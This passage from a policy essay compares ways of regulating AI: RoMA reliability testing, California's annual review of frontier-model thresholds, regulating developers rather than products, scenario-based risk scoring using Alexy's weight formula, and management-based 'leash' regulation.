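The simplest kind of proof takes a lot of testing. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a single failure, its true failure rate is probably below 3/*n* (with 95% confidence):

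- for a limit of one failure in 1,000, it must pass 3,000 tests
- for aviation's limit of one in a billion, it must pass 3 billion

RoMA, the tool that Levy and Perl recommend, needs far fewer tests. It makes small random changes to an input and each time records the system's highest confidence score for a wrong answer. If those scores follow a bell curve, after a mathematical adjustment where necessary, the tool can calculate how often the system would choose a wrong answer, even if it never did during testing. On small networks for avoiding aircraft collisions, RoMA's results differed from exact calculations by less than 1%.

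This could work well for a braking system or the retinal software, but it is much less useful for a general-purpose model. Nobody can define the range of inputs for a product that people use for all kinds of tasks, and the scores don't always follow a bell curve. RoMA also measures accidental errors, so a certificate that a model rarely makes mistakes would not show whether it can help somebody attack a hospital's network. A very reliable model might be better at helping with such an attack.

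### California's yearly review

Whatever criteria a law uses to decide what it covers, someone has to keep them up to date. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The law requires the state's Department of Technology to review these definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, starting by 1 January 2027.

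Officials conducting the review must consider whether a developer could tell before training that the law would cover it, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders could verify the result. Compute and revenue meet all three criteria better than measured capability does, so the department may find it hard to recommend a capability trigger even if it thinks one would cover the right models.

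The weakness is that the department can only recommend changes, so the yearly report can easily become a routine document that nobody acts on. Even the Commission, which can amend its list itself, left it unchanged after its first review.

But the EU's annual review covers only new uses and new prohibitions, while California's covers the boundary of the category itself. A legislator who wants to move that boundary will have a public document with reasons and perhaps a proposed number, which is a much better basis for a change than a scandal. No one can say before the first report whether legislators will use it. Congress could also make the review irrelevant, since a draft bill described by Pillsbury (2026) would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

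### Regulating the developer

California's revenue test already draws on another proposal, to regulate companies instead of their products. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They would apply rules to the few large companies that build the most capable models, and regulators might identify those companies by how much they spend on AI research.

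This has the advantage of covering dangers that arise before there is a product to classify, such as thieves stealing an unreleased model or a company giving one broad access to its own computers. It also suits agents. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that rules built around a particular model or system will tend to miss risks that appear only once agents are working in real settings, and that occasional inspections are a poor way to oversee agents. A regulator in ongoing contact with the developer could monitor its products as they change.

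Wang and colleagues object to rules for general-purpose models because the models' many uses have no common regulatory goal, so rules that try to cover them all end up "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". This objection applies even more strongly to rules for whole companies. A company could have excellent security and still sell a chatbot that unfairly treats applicants with employment gaps. A test based on company size would probably also miss a small firm that trained a dangerous protein model.

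The best reply is that developer rules should cover only dangers that don't depend on a particular use, such as theft or loss of control, and leave hiring and lending to use-based rules. This narrows the proposal but gives the rules a definite purpose. They would still leave a gap for the small firm, and closing it would require a power to designate individual models.

The location of AI developers is a harder obstacle to overcome. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, a 2026 study of countries outside the two leading AI powers, cites the analyst Anton Leicht, who concludes that the tractable task for such countries is governing how people deploy models. The EU can make foreign developers comply because those developers want its 450 million customers. A country with five million people has less leverage over a company in San Francisco, but it can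 still regulate how its own employers use a chatbot.

### Rating scenarios instead of uses

If most countries will go on regulating uses, they need better ways to rate them. Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, criticise the AI Act for taking a static view in which a system's field largely settles its risk in advance. They would rate realistic scenarios instead, using a method adapted from research on climate change. It looks at four things:

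- the hazard, such as a biased ranking
- exposure, meaning who and what the hazard could affect
- the vulnerability of those people
- the response, meaning whatever could prevent or repair the harm

These interact. A biased ranking matters less if a recruiter reads every CV, and more if the applicants have few other places to apply. Novelli and colleagues then ask whether the legal duties are proportionate, drawing on the work of the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. In his weight formula, if the two interests are equally important in the abstract, the calculation is:

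weight = (harm without the duties × certainty) ÷ (burden of the duties × certainty)

Alexy scores harms and burdens as 1 for light, 2 for moderate and 4 for serious. He scores certainty as 1 if the evidence is reliable, 1/2 if the claim is plausible and 1/4 if it is merely not obviously false. A result above 1 favours imposing the duties.

At the haulage company that ranks 200 applicants with a chatbot, the possible harm is serious if the manager opens only the top 20 CVs. The burden of the duties is moderate and certain. If the evidence of bias is only plausible, the result is (4 × 1/2) ÷ (2 × 1) = 1, a tie. If a good study confirms the bias, the result rises to 2, which favours the duties. If the manager reads all 200 CVs, the harm may be light, and the result is then only 1/2 even with the good study.

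The method therefore deals with the changed-risk mismatch, because the rating changes when recruiters start to rely on the software more. But the rating also depends heavily on judgment. Moving any of the four scores up or down one step would have broken the tie, so an employer that did its own scoring could adjust a score to get the lower rating, which Gasiola and colleagues warn about as "risk hacking".

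Novelli and colleagues suggest three uses for their method. The objection is strongest where deployers use the method to argue that their systems don't belong in the high-risk tier, and matters less where firms use it to manage risks that the law already requires them to manage. It is weakest where the Commission does the scoring for a delegated act, since the Commission has no product to sell and would have to defend its scores in public. A published method would also have helped in the Commission's first review, where nobody could tell how risky a companion chatbot had to be. Novelli and colleagues, writing before the final text of the Act, thought the first two uses more feasible, but firms that score their own products have the most reason to score them low.

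### Making firms look for the risks

Scenario ratings still require somebody to think of the scenario. In *Leashes Not Guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) doubt that regulators can do this for a technology as varied and changeable as AI. A guardrail keeps cars on a course that engineers have already chosen, but regulators have no such course for a model that can do thousands of things. They prefer regulation that works like a leash, which lets a dog explore while its owner keeps hold of it.

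In practice this means management-based regulation, which requires each firm to look for the risks of its own products, plan how to control them, test whether the controls work and keep records that a regulator can inspect. A chatbot company would have to find out whether customers were using its product to rank job applicants and, if they were, control the risks, even if no list of regulated uses included hiring and the company had never marketed the product for it. The method therefore handles uses missing from a list and products with no fixed purpose, the two mismatches that cause the most trouble for lists.

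The economist Bronwyn Howell disagrees. In a report summarised in HealthExec's *4 points crucial to the nimble regulation of GenAI*, she argues that risk management can't prevent harms that nobody can predict, and that society will have to learn about some of them by suffering them. She prefers rules for specific uses.

No firm will foresee everything, but a rule for a specific use also depends on somebody foreseeing that use, and EU legislators did not foresee companion chatbots. A firm that has to keep monitoring its product after release at least has a chance of noticing an unexpected harm early because, unlike the legislature, it can see how people use the product.

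A firm can produce excellent paperwork without making anything safer, and only a skilled inspector will notice. Coglianese and Crum accept that regulators of AI this versatile will need money and talented staff. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people in the summer of 2026, and Colorado funded less than half of one extra position.

Colorado's experience also shows that such duties can be hard to keep in law. Its 2024 law required risk programmes and yearly assessments, which were effectively management-based regulation, but legislators removed these requirements before anyone had enforced them. Duties limited to large developers would be more likely to last, because those developers already employ people to do this work, but they would not cover businesses such as landlords and haulage companies.
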